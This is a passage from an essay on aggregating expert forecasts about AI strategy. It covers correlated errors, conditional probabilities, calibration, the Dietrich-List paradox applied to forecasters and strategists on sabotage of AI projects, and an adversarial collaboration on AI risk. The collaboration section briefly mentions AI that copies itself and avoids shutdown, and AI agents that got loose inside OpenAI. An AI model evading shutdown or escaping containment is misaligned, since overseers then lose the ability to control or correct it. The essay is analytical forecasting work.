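List's figures assume that advisers err independently of one another, and that a mistake on one premise does not make a mistake on another more likely. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that juries and many expert panels violate the first assumption because their members judge from the same evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), secret ballots do not solve this. People who never speak to one another can still rely on the same method, concepts or misleading witness.

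Suppose 101 forecasters are each right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Now suppose they all rely on one chart. There is an 80% chance that the chart is a good guide, in which case each forecaster is right 70% of the time, and a 20% chance that it is misleading, in which case each is right only 20% of the time. Each is still right 60% of the time overall, but the majority is right only about 80% of the time, and adding another thousand forecasters would not help.

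The second assumption fails if strategists get their view of AI from forecasters. One bad chart could then lead forecasters to misjudge takeoff and strategists to misjudge how frightened Beijing will be, and dividing the premises between the two groups would not protect against that shared error.

Voting also works poorly when a premise is very specific. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a climate panel asked whether the world will warm by exactly 2.3 degrees. Even if it will, most competent members may say no, because the evidence also fits nearby figures. A panel asked whether AI will automate its own research in 2031 would face the same difficulty, and its members would convey more by giving a probability, such as 15%, than by voting.

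A yes-or-no vote on each premise discards how confident the voters are. Delaney's credences for the three premises of MAIM are all above 50%, so specialists who shared them would vote yes on all three and accept the conclusion. But Delaney multiplies the credences and finds the conclusion only about 25% likely.

### Premises that depend on one another

Specialists who give probabilities avoid that mistake, but the reader then has to combine the numbers correctly. The following example uses invented numbers. Forecasters estimate how likely each takeoff speed is. Specialists on the rival country estimate how likely that country is to fear disempowerment at each speed. Security engineers and former officials estimate how likely a frightened rival is to carry out sabotage.

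| Takeoff | Probability | Rival fears disempowerment | Rival sabotages if it fears this | Fear and sabotage at this speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.035 |
| Medium | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.096 |
| Fast | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.027 |
| Average or total | | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.158 |

In a slow takeoff, the rival has plenty of time for sabotage but sees little to fear, while in a fast one it is frightened but has almost no time to act. Multiplying along each row and adding the results gives the correct figure, 0.158. A reader who knew only the two averages might multiply them and get 0.48 × 0.50 = 0.24, which is about 50% too high.

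The 0.50 is wrong because it gives slow takeoff a weight of one half, its overall probability. The rival sabotages only if it is afraid, and slow takeoff accounts for only about 10% of the cases in which it is afraid (0.05 out of 0.48). Medium takeoff accounts for 33% and fast takeoff for 56%. With those weights, the chance that a frightened rival carries out sabotage is 0.33, and 0.48 × 0.33 gives the correct 0.158.

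Multiplying averages can also give too low an answer. Suppose a fast takeoff required the leader to put all its chips in a few vulnerable places, so that the values in the sabotage column were 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7. The correct total would be 0.29, but multiplying the averages would give 0.18.

If a strategist gives a single figure for the chance that a frightened rival would attack, that figure will depend on the strategist's own unstated forecast of takeoff speed. Given the sabotage column in the table, a strategist who thought slow takeoff 80% likely, and the other two speeds 10% each, would say 45% instead of 33%. Asking for a separate answer at each speed keeps the strategist's amateur forecast out of the calculation.

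Statisticians have developed this approach for public policy. In *Coherent combination of probabilistic outputs for group decision making*, Leonelli, Riccomagno and Smith (2017) warn that systems linking several experts' models often pass only averages from one model to the next, which can lead officials to choose the wrong policy. Multiplying averages is safe only when the product of the averages equals the average of the product. That condition fails in the takeoff example because takeoff speed affects both fear and sabotage.

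*A decision support system for addressing food security in the UK* (2020) uses the example of household food poverty in Warwickshire, England, where officials might give free school meals to more pupils or to fewer. Doctors judge the effects on health, teachers those on exam results, sociologists those on social cohesion, and policymakers the cost. Each panel accepts the other panels' judgements on their own subjects and makes its estimates conditional on the quantities those panels oversee. All the panels must use the same figures for anything they share, such as the price of oil. In the takeoff example, the people estimating fear and those estimating sabotage must likewise use the forecasters' takeoff probabilities and the same definition of "fast".

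Conditional estimates can take a lot of work. If six yes-or-no premises each depended on all the earlier ones, the experts would have to supply 63 probabilities. Leonelli and colleagues reduce the number by first having the panels agree on which quantities depend directly on which others. In their simplified model, once pupils' health is known, exam results and social cohesion make no further difference to the cost of a policy, so the people estimating costs need only consider different levels of health.

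Dividing the work also makes the estimate easier to revise. Using nuclear emergencies as an example, *Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support Systems* (2015) argues for linking separate models, partly because each panel keeps revising its own model as the science changes. If forecasters changed the takeoff probabilities to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, a reader could calculate the new total, 0.203, without consulting the strategists again.

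Leonelli and colleagues assume that the panels work as a team. The panels must agree on which policies to compare, how to value the outcomes, which quantities depend on which, and who is expert in what. The people working on food poverty broadly did agree, but MAIM's supporters and critics disagree about most of these things. A single reader can settle these questions alone, but a mistake about which quantities depend on which would affect every later calculation.

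### Weighting experts within a group

When experts disagree about a premise and vote yes or no, the reader can weight their votes by reliability. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush with showing in 1982 that each vote should have a weight of log(r/(1 − r)), where r is the voter's reliability. This rule is optimal if the voters err independently and the reader knows each voter's reliability.

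With natural logarithms, someone who is right 60% of the time gets a weight of 0.41, someone who is right 90% of the time gets 2.20, and someone who is right half the time gets 0. One 90% expert therefore outvotes five opposing 60% experts, but not six.

In practice the reader has to estimate r, and short track records are unreliable. A person whose true accuracy is 60% has about a 5% chance of getting at least 9 answers out of 10 right. In a panel of 20 such people, one will probably do so by luck and receive a weight several times too large. Someone with 10 out of 10 would get an infinite weight. A simple precaution is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record, which turns 9 out of 10 into 10 out of 12 and reduces the weight from 2.20 to 1.61. When records are shorter than this or missing, equal weights are safer.

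A strategist's track record is a better basis for weighting their estimates than their reputation. In the model from *Towards Group Learning* (2022), judges estimate an expert's competence from how often they expect to agree with that expert. If strategists rated one another this way, the ones with conventional opinions would get the most weight, whether or not those opinions were correct.

Experts who give probabilities need a different rule. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) proposes converting each probability to log-odds, adding them, and multiplying the sum by a "trust weight" α. Suppose two forecasters both say 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1. If α is 1, their odds multiply to 16 to 1, or 94%. This is right if they started from even odds and found separate evidence. If α is one half, the answer stays at 80%, which is right if they read the same report or both repeated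 a base rate of 80%. If they share some of their evidence, α should be between one half and 1. At 0.75, the combined figure is 89%.

### Correcting for poor calibration

A reader can adjust an overconfident expert's probabilities before combining them. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) uses a standard method that converts each probability to log-odds, multiplies by a slope a, adds a constant b, and converts the result back to a probability. Both a and b come from comparing the expert's past forecasts with what happened. A slope below 1 moves every probability towards 50%, and a negative b lowers every one.

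Among the national security officials Friedman studied, claims they considered 90% likely were true 58% of the time, and claims they considered 10% likely were true 32% of the time. A slope of about 0.25 and a constant of about −0.22 fit both figures. With these values, a stated 95% becomes 62% and a stated 70% becomes about 50%.

Such corrections compound when the premises are multiplied together. Three conditional premises at 90% each give a combined probability of 73%, but correcting each to 58% reduces it to 20%. Applying the officials' correction to a well-calibrated expert would therefore make a plausible plan look much less likely to succeed than it is. The expert's own record is a better basis for a correction. If the expert has no record, the next best is the record of people who answer similar questions in a similar way.

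An average of experts' forecasts can be badly calibrated even when each expert's forecasts need no correction. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) describes two weather forecasters over a period divided into thirds.

| Part of the period | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Average | How often it rains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Middle third | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Never |
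| Last third | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Suppose two weather forecasters are both perfectly calibrated, so that it rains on a third of the days when either says one-third and on two-thirds of the days when either says two-thirds. But when they both say one-third, it never rains. Averaging their forecasts still gives one-third on those days, because it loses what each knows that the other doesn't. A panel that answers many questions should therefore check both its combined forecasts and its members' own forecasts against events. In tests on forecasts by language models, *Two Heads Are Better Than One* found that recalibrating a single model usually did not make it as accurate as the best pair.

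### Different weights for different premises

Dietrich and List (2017) show in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two* that giving forecasters more weight on takeoff and strategists more weight on sabotage conflicts with other reasonable requirements, even though it seems natural. In their premise-based pooling, a group first combines its members' probabilities for each premise, then works out the probabilities of everything else. To find the chance that two premises are both true, it also needs an estimate of how they are correlated, which might come from the members' own opinions. If it knows only that one premise has probability 0.48 and the other 0.50, the chance that both are true could be anything from 0 to 0.48.

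Dietrich and List require the group's probability for a premise to depend only on what its members think about that premise. They also require that if every member is certain that one premise implies another, the group is too. When the premises are logically linked in particular ways, the only rule that meets both requirements is a weighted average in which each person has the same weight on every premise. So a forecaster with 80% of the weight on takeoff would also have to get 80% on Chinese politics.

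Suppose, for example, that a forecaster and a strategist are both certain that China will attack an American AI project if, and only if, AI takes over AI research. The forecaster gives both events 80%, and the strategist gives both 20%. If the group uses the forecaster's figure for AI taking over research and the strategist's figure for the attack, it will give the first event 80% and the second 20%, although both members are certain that neither will happen without the other.

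Conditional estimates avoid this clash. The strategist puts the chance of an attack at 100% if AI takes over the research and at zero if it doesn't. Combined with the forecaster's 80% for the takeover, these estimates give an 80% chance of an attack. This breaks the first requirement, because the group's figure for the attack now depends on the forecaster's view of AI. But Dietrich and List justify that requirement partly on the grounds that people form their beliefs about basic premises without relying on their beliefs about other things. The strategist's 20% for an attack came entirely from a forecast about AI, so it wasn't a basic judgement about China.

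## When the combined answer contradicts both groups

Taking each premise from its own experts can produce a conclusion that all of those experts reject. *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2004) illustrates the problem with a committee on climate change. Half of its members are experts on whether carbon dioxide emissions are above a critical threshold, and the other half are experts on whether emissions above that threshold would cause global warming. The committee lets each half settle its own question. Its rules also require it to accept any judgement that all the members share.

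| | Emissions are above the threshold | If they are, there will be global warming | There will be global warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on emissions | True | False | False |
| Experts on the effect of emissions | False | True | False |
| Committee, following its experts | True | True | True |

Every member's opinions are consistent. The experts on emissions think that the world has passed the threshold but that no warming will follow. Their colleagues think that passing it would cause warming but that the world has not done so. If the committee follows its experts on both premises, it must accept that global warming will occur, which all of its members deny. In the discursive dilemma, by contrast, at least one adviser accepted the conclusion.

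The same can happen with AI. In the next table, "a decisive lead is coming" means that one state will get within reach of a decisive strategic advantage, and "rivals strike" means that its rivals attack its AI programme to stop it.

| | A decisive lead is coming | If it came, rivals would strike | Rivals will strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | True | False | False |
| Strategists | False | True | False |
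| Premise-by-premise deference | True | True | True |

Real people hold opinions close to these. Rendall and colleagues think officials may be too sceptical of superintelligence to attack over it. Mazarr fears a hair-trigger balance but doubts that anyone will gain absolute dominance.

### Why no voting rule solves the problem

Dietrich and List prove that if the propositions are connected, no procedure for turning members' judgements into group judgements can meet three conditions and always give consistent results. Universal domain requires the procedure to work whatever the members believe, as long as each member has a consistent opinion on every proposition. Minimal rights requires that at least two members can each settle at least one proposition for the whole group. The unanimity principle requires the group to accept whatever all its members accept.

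Two propositions count as connected if some third claim on the list is compatible with either one alone but not with both together. The third claim can also be a set of claims, and any of the propositions may be negated. For example, "a decisive lead is coming" and "if it came, rivals would strike" are connected because "rivals will not strike" is compatible with either one but contradicts the two together. The theorem applies when every pair of propositions on the list is connected, as in both tables.

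The proof starts with one member who has the right to settle a proposition *p* and another who has the right to settle *q*. Because *p* and *q* are connected, there is a third claim that is compatible with each but not with both. Universal domain allows a case in which the first member believes *p* and the third claim, the second believes *q* and the third claim, and everyone else agrees with one or the other of them. The group must then accept *p* and *q* because of the two members' rights, and the third claim because everyone believes it, even though the three can't all be true.

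The conflict remains when groups of experts replace individuals, even if a group can use its authority only when all its members agree. It also remains when some questions are left open, since the theorem requires the group's judgements to be consistent but not complete. *Expert Classification Aggregation* (2024) proves that a similar conflict arises when experts sort objects into categories.

The theorem generalises a paradox about personal liberty that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970. In Sen's example, two men called Lewd and Prude have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy making Prude read it even more. Suppose each man may decide between reading the book himself and nobody reading it. Society must then rank Lewd reading it above nobody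 reading it, and nobody reading it above Prude reading it. But both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so the ranking is circular.

In Sen's case, choosing between liberty and unanimity is a question of values. With experts there is a fact to get right, so the question is whether following the experts or respecting unanimity finds the truth more often. Dietrich and List leave that open, saying it depends on how competent people are on each proposition and whether they judge independently.

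### The same conflict in probabilities

The same problem can arise when experts give probabilities. In the example below, the numbers are invented and rivals strike only if a decisive lead comes.

| | A decisive lead comes | Rivals strike if it comes | Rivals strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Strategists | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Each premise from its experts | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

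Both groups think a strike is unlikely, but someone who takes the probability of each premise from the group with the relevant expertise will think a strike more likely than not. If the forecasters had given the second premise a probability of 0.1, both groups would have put the chance of a strike at 8%, and the combined answer would still have been 64%.

The conflict remains even if both groups get equal weight on each premise. The combined answer is then 0.45 × 0.5, or about 23%, which is still higher than either group's answer. To bring it down to the forecasters' 16%, a reader would have to give each group only about 39% of the weight on its own premise, and so trust both groups more outside their fields than inside them.

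Herzberg (2017), in *Respect for experts vs. respect for unanimity*, proves that the paradox extends to methods of combining probabilities in general. He discusses two ways around it, excluding sets of opinions that could bring the experts' rights into conflict and avoiding lists of questions on which every issue depends on every other. Herzberg published a corrigendum in 2021, but the example above doesn't depend on his proof because it uses only multiplication.

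### Ways to avoid the contradiction

Dietrich and List show that the contradiction disappears if even one person defers to the experts on every premise outside their own field. The group can then adopt that person's opinions, which are consistent and agree with the experts on each premise. A forecaster who accepted the strategists' 80% for the second premise would put the chance of a strike at 64%, and the two groups would no longer be unanimous. This works only if the forecaster believes the strategists know better. A reader who defers on both premises also breaks the unanimity, but can't use this to justify deferring, because whether to defer is the question.

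People can also stay agnostic outside their field. A forecaster would then have to stay silent about the conclusion as well as about how rivals would react, because saying that a lead is coming and that rivals won't strike implies that they would tolerate the lead. In the numerical example, a forecaster who gave 80% for the lead and had no view on the second premise could say only that the chance of a strike is between 0 and 80%. A strategist who gave 80% for the second premise and had no view on the first would have to give the same range. The combined answer of 64% contradicts neither of them. This is the easiest solution to arrange, because whoever runs the survey can simply not ask people about the conclusion or about premises outside their field. It would also discourage trespassing, but it throws away anything useful the forecasters know about rivals or the strategists know about AI.

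Another way to avoid the contradiction is to give experts authority only over questions that have no bearing on one another. Dietrich and List compare this to people who each live on their own desert island. It would work for a panel on AI and a panel on fisheries, but not here, because a reader splits a proposal into premises in order to combine them again. The organisers could ask only about the two premises and leave out "rivals will strike". The experts would then never contradict the combined answer in public, though they would still disbelieve it.

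Authority can also be conditional, so that experts lose it when it conflicts with a unanimous judgement or with other experts' authority. *Scientific Consensus Without Inconsistency* (Marcoci and Nguyen 2020) studies the problem for large scientific collaborations, such as the search for gravitational waves, whose members must rely on one another's expertise. It argues that experts whose beliefs conflict should waive their expert status, which guarantees that the discipline as a whole stays consistent.

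Consistency matters to a discipline that has to publish a single account of its results, but in the AI example, conditional authority would take authority away from both groups just when their expertise changed the answer. The reader would be left with their shared belief that a strike is unlikely, which each group holds only because of an opinion outside its field. Forecasters who disliked the combined answer could also cancel the strategists' authority by announcing a low enough guess about rivals. It would be safer to treat a conflict as a reason to question the experts again, and to let them keep their authority while they answer.

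Kretz (2024), in *Essays on Individual and Collective Decision Making*, gives a general test that suggests one more solution. Kretz treats unanimity as a right that belongs to the whole group, and considers sets of claims that cannot all be true but would be compatible if any one were dropped. The rights are consistent if and only if, for every such set, the groups with authority over its claims share at least one member. "A lead is coming", "if it came, rivals would strike" and "rivals will not strike" form such a set. The forecasters have authority over the first claim, the strategists over the second and the whole group over the third. No one belongs to all three groups, so the rights are inconsistent.

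Suppose instead that someone who knows both fields joins both panels, and that each panel must be unanimous to settle its premise. The contradiction then cannot arise, because the shared member would have to believe all three claims at once. But this gives one person a veto over both panels, and few people know both fields well enough to deserve it.

With more premises, the combined answers can be inconsistent even if every two panels overlap. In an example from Kretz, a company wants three qualifications in a new hire, and each of its three candidates has a different two. Three departments choose among the candidates, and each pair of departments may insist on a different qualification. Any two of these pairs share a department, but no department belongs to all three pairs. The departments can therefore insist on all three qualifications, even though no candidate has all of them.

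### Overruling a unanimous judgement

The remaining possibility is to accept the 64% and overrule both groups. This may be reasonable, though it sounds arrogant, because people can agree on a conclusion for incompatible reasons. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, imagines a poor, traditional country whose people all want a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to end their old way of life, which they would welcome. Others love that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity and argues that an international organisation should not treat it as a reason to pay for the bridge.

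The forecasters and strategists also have incompatible reasons for expecting no strike. The forecasters think a decisive lead is coming but that rivals would put up with it. The strategists think rivals would not put up with such a lead, but they don't expect one.

Mongin thinks that when people agree for conflicting reasons, their agreement gives an observer no reason to accept or reject their shared conclusion, unless the observer has some principle for choosing between the reasons. Premise-by-premise deference is one such principle, in which the observer follows whoever is expert on each point. The case for the 64% therefore depends entirely on how well the experts judge their own premises.

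Agreeing on a range of plausible probabilities does not prevent spurious unanimity. In an example from *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), two politicians with opposed ideologies are considering a reform. Both accept a range of 20% to 80% for the probability of the event that decides whom the reform would help, but they can still reach the same verdict on the reform by relying on different figures within that range. Forecasters and strategists who jointly reported a 10% to 80% chance of a decisive lead might also be relying on opposite ends of their range.

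Mongin also has an example in which an observer should believe the opposite of what two people say, although both have reasoned perfectly. In an urn of black and white balls, 5% are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer then asks each for the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even (zero or two). Someone who drew a white ball will say 5%, because the number is even only if the other person drew one too. If both say 5%, the observer can infer that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even.

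The example works because each person has information that the other lacks. Once they hear each other's answers, both will realize that there were two white balls and change their answer from 5% to 100%. From then on, the observer should believe what they agree on.

The reader, or whoever runs the panel, can test the 64% by showing each group the other's estimates and reasons, then asking both groups again. If the forecasters just hadn't thought hard about rivals, and the strategists hadn't thought hard about AI, their answers should move towards 64%. If both groups still think a strike is unlikely, they may be stubborn, or they may know something that the two premises leave out.

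### When to trust the 64%

The 64% is sound if the forecasters' 20% and the strategists' 10% reflect no information that the experts on those premises lack. In that case, the forecasters' 16% and the strategists' 8% are each a good estimate multiplied by a guess. Each is low only because of the guess, so a reader who ignores the guesses has no reason to give weight to either conclusion, or to the fact that both are low.

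Overconfidence in the strategists' own estimate would not be enough to justify the low answers. If their 80% needed as large a correction as the officials' estimates in Friedman's study, it would fall to about 53%, and the combined figure would be about 43%, still well above what either group believes.

The 64% is misleading if the low conclusions reflect evidence that is missing from the estimates for the premises. Instead of multiplying, a forecaster may start from the historical fact that states hardly ever attack their rivals' programmes, conclude that a strike is unlikely, and only then choose 20% for the second premise to fit. The 20% then reflects that fact, and the reader should check whether the strategists' 80% already accounts for it.

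The closest historical record is of attacks on nuclear programmes. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, surveys cases in which states bombed nuclear facilities or considered doing so, and finds such attacks "relatively rare". That rarity is a poor guide to a race for superintelligence, because most nuclear programmes did not threaten anyone with domination. Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, studied every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear infrastructure or seriously considered it. (Kreps is the political scientist who favours a quick race to AGI.) They found that states were more likely to attack when they believed the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deterred states less than earlier scholars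 had argued. These findings give some support to the strategists' belief that a frightened rival would strike.

According to Good Authority, the data include states that seriously considered an attack and decided against it. These cases matter because they resemble a race to superintelligence more closely than cases in which a programme worried nobody, and because without them a reader could not tell how often frightened states hold back. In the same data, states were much more likely to consider attacking authoritarian countries' programmes than those of democracies. That is a reason to give separate estimates for a Chinese strike on an American AI programme and for an American strike on a Chinese one.

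Suppose, with an invented figure, that states have attacked one in ten of the programmes that seriously frightened them. The usual odds of an attack are then 1 to 9. The strategists' 80% is odds of 4 to 1, so the prospect of a decisive lead would have to multiply the usual odds by 36. If the strategists had overlooked this history and, after considering it, decided that a multiplier of six was more reasonable, their estimate would fall to 40% and the combined answer to 32%. But this history belongs to their field, so they may well have already taken it into account when they said 80%. Lowering their figure because of it would then count the same evidence twice.

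When a premise involves both fields, estimates from outside its main field can also contain expertise. The forecasters may doubt that rivals would strike, because they expect the decisive advance to come from better algorithms, which spies might not notice in time. They know more than most strategists about how such advances happen. The strategists may doubt that a lead is coming, because they expect rival governments to steal the leading model, and some of them know more about espionage than most forecasters.

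If so, the reader should make each doubt a separate premise. Suppose the forecasters' 80% was the chance that one state would pull far ahead if nobody stole its work, and security experts give the lead a 50% chance of surviving theft. Suppose also that the strategists' 80% assumed the rival had noticed the lead, and AI researchers and intelligence analysts give the rival a 40% chance of noticing in time. The chance of a strike is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 13%. That is between the two groups' original answers, so both would have been roughly right to think a strike unlikely.

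But each extra premise lowers the answer, which is how Silver arrived at 2% for Trump. The experts who gave the original figures should therefore first say what those figures assumed. If the strategists' 80% already allowed for the chance that a rival would notice too late, the 40% should be left out of the calculation, and the answer is 32%.

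## Finding which disagreements change the policy

A reader may not need to decide whether the chance of a strike is 13%, 32% or 64%. If a state should do the same thing at all three figures, the dispute can stay unresolved. Otherwise, the reader can look for the premise that changes the policy and spend most of their effort on it.

### Granting the other side's premise

One test is to ask each side which policy it would recommend if the other side were right about a disputed premise. If both would change their recommendations, the dispute depends on that premise, and evidence about it is worth collecting. If neither would, they disagree about something else, perhaps another premise or a question of values.

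Sometimes resolving a forecasting disagreement would change only one side's policy. In the dispute over MAIM, Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly. If Hendrycks and colleagues accepted that, they would lose their main reason for threatening sabotage, because no single project would be about to give its owner command over everyone else. If Mazarr instead accepted a sudden takeoff, he would still doubt that sabotage could work, though he admits that states might behave differently if a single, profound threshold made one of them fear strategic defeat. He also argues that a state that raced fast enough would reach superintelligence before its rival could strike, and a faster takeoff strengthens that objection. MAIM's supporters would therefore also have to convince him that sabotage could work.

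The test can also stop people from arguing about the wrong premise. In their CSIS paper on restraint, Lonergan and Jensen hold that a gap between the US and a rival matters only if it is large enough to undermine American security, and they think nuclear deterrence keeps the US secure. Convincing them that China will lead in AI for years could leave their strategy mostly unchanged, but convincing them that AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent, as Pimpale argues, would undercut it.

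### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed about AI and asked them to find the questions behind their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) calls this an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together, show that they can state each other's views fairly, and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

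The project followed up the institute's 2022 tournament and had 22 participants. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The project had no team of strategists, so it is more useful as a trial of the method than as evidence about how states behave.

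The participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated online, and every two weeks each had a video call with an opponent, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. Most of these questions were due to be answered by 2030.

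Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers chose 33 for ten-minute forecasts and four for longer ones. For each event, participants estimated how likely it was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. The organisers then worked out what each person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe would have to be if the event didn't happen.

Views hardly changed, with the median sceptic's estimate going from 0.10% to 0.12% and the median concerned participant's from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned group lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously, which had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main reason the groups still disagreed, since each could summarise the other's case much as that group did.

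The table gives the median answers for six of the events. Because they are medians, the figures in a row do not fit together exactly.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk of catastrophe if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
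| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
| Major powers are at war for at least a year | 12% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

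The question about METR narrowed the gap between opponents most, but only slightly. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of two participants with the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake put the risk at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR found these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would barely move, so the gap would widen to about 30 points. If METR had not found them by the end of 2030, Yael's estimate would drop to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. On average, weighting each result by how likely the two thought it was, the gap would shrink by about one point, or 5%.

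A person who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of later putting it at 1%, because then their estimate should already be higher. So when two people's estimates are this far apart, there can't be a single question that both expect to resolve their disagreement.

Among questions due to be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would change their views if alignment researchers did, though this would not move the median sceptic. The sceptics would change theirs if superforecasters did. Because participants mostly deferred to their own side, it is harder to use the debate to decide which experts to trust.

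A war between major powers would roughly double the concerned group's estimate, so their forecast about AI depends partly on a strategic premise that neither group had any special authority to judge.

The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI, such as the death of half of humanity, within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics didn't expect this until 2450. The groups disagreed more about timing than about whether AI could ever be dangerous.

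### What has followed

The Forecasting Research Institute said in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, its summary of the project, that it was exploring "counterpart credences", which measure how far one side would move if the other were right about how likely an event is. The two groups' medians allow a rough estimate. If the sceptics accepted the concerned group's 25% for the METR finding but kept their own view of what it would mean, they would put the risk of catastrophe at 0.25 × 1.0% + 0.75 × 0.10%, or about 0.3%. If the concerned group accepted the sceptics' 1%, they would stay at about 23%. Adopting the other side's probability for the finding would therefore hardly move either group.

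The two sides may also have pictured different findings. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that, if asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried participant might imagine an AI defying a powerful government, while a sceptic might imagine a harmless case that barely meets the criteria. Anyone who asks two sides to grant a premise should therefore describe the event in detail first.

Most of the questions will stay open until 2030, but some of the events they cover have begun to happen. AI has solved novel mathematical problems, though both groups' own answers imply that this shouldn't change their estimates much. The AI agents that got loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 are more relevant because they bear on the question about METR, but that question resolves yes only if an evaluator concludes that leading models can do all three of the things it lists.

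People are stubborn in debates outside AI too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% gave answers that the paper classed as "complicated", often because each theory held under different conditions.

The institute's project looked for questions that would change people's probability estimates, but those questions might not change the policies people recommend. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance. If that is right, the two groups' estimates could differ by a factor of 25 without leading them to recommend different policies.

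### The threshold at which the advice changes

Whether a difference in probability affects policy depends on costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dispersing a country's data centres costs 10 and would avert a loss of 50 if a rival struck. Dispersal is worthwhile when 50 times the chance of a strike is more than 10, so the threshold is 20%.

The table applies this threshold to the forecasters and strategists who thought a strike unlikely for incompatible reasons.

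| Way of reaching an estimate | Chance of a strike | Average loss averted | Worth a cost of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the strategists on everything | 8% | 4 | No |
| Average the two groups' conclusions | 12% | 6 | No |
| Follow the forecasters on everything | 16% | 8 | No |
| Average the two groups on each premise, then multiply | 23% | 11 | Yes, barely |
| Take each premise from its own experts | 64% | 32 | Yes |

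The country would leave its data centres where they are whether the right figure is 16% or 8%, so settling that disagreement between the forecasters and strategists would not change the policy. Taking the estimate for each premise from the experts on that premise does reverse the advice. Nobody has learned anything new about AI or the rival, so the change in policy comes entirely from the rule for combining the estimates.

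Every row in the table supports a precaution that costs less than 4, and no row supports one that costs more than 32, so the choice of row affects the decision only when the cost is between those figures. It therefore makes sense to work out the threshold before arguing at length about how to combine experts.

The threshold also helps identify which premise matters. If the forecasters are right that a decisive lead is 80% likely, dispersal is worthwhile as long as the chance of a strike in response is above 25%. The strategists put that chance at 80%. Even the severe correction for overconfidence that suits the average official would only lower it to about 53%, so doubts about the strategists' calibration don't change the policy.

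Spies might also steal the leading model, which gives the lead only a 50% chance of surviving. The chance of a strike then falls to 32%, and the precaution is still worth taking. If the rival might also fail to notice the lead in time, dispersal is worthwhile only if the chance of noticing is above 62.5%. The researchers and analysts in that example put it at 40%. Unless the strategists had already allowed for this in their 80%, the decision depends on this premise, and better information about what the rival can see would be more useful than another survey about takeoff.

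These calculations assume that dispersal always works. If it worked half the time, the threshold would double to 40%. The threshold also depends on how bad the loss would be, which is partly a value judgement. Someone who put the loss at 200 would have a threshold of 5% and would disperse the data centres on either group's estimate.

### Acting without agreement

When the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold and nobody can narrow them, a state still has to act. Several writers recommend hedging, which means choosing policies that would do reasonably well whichever forecast is right, but all of their plans depend on some assumptions about what AI will do.

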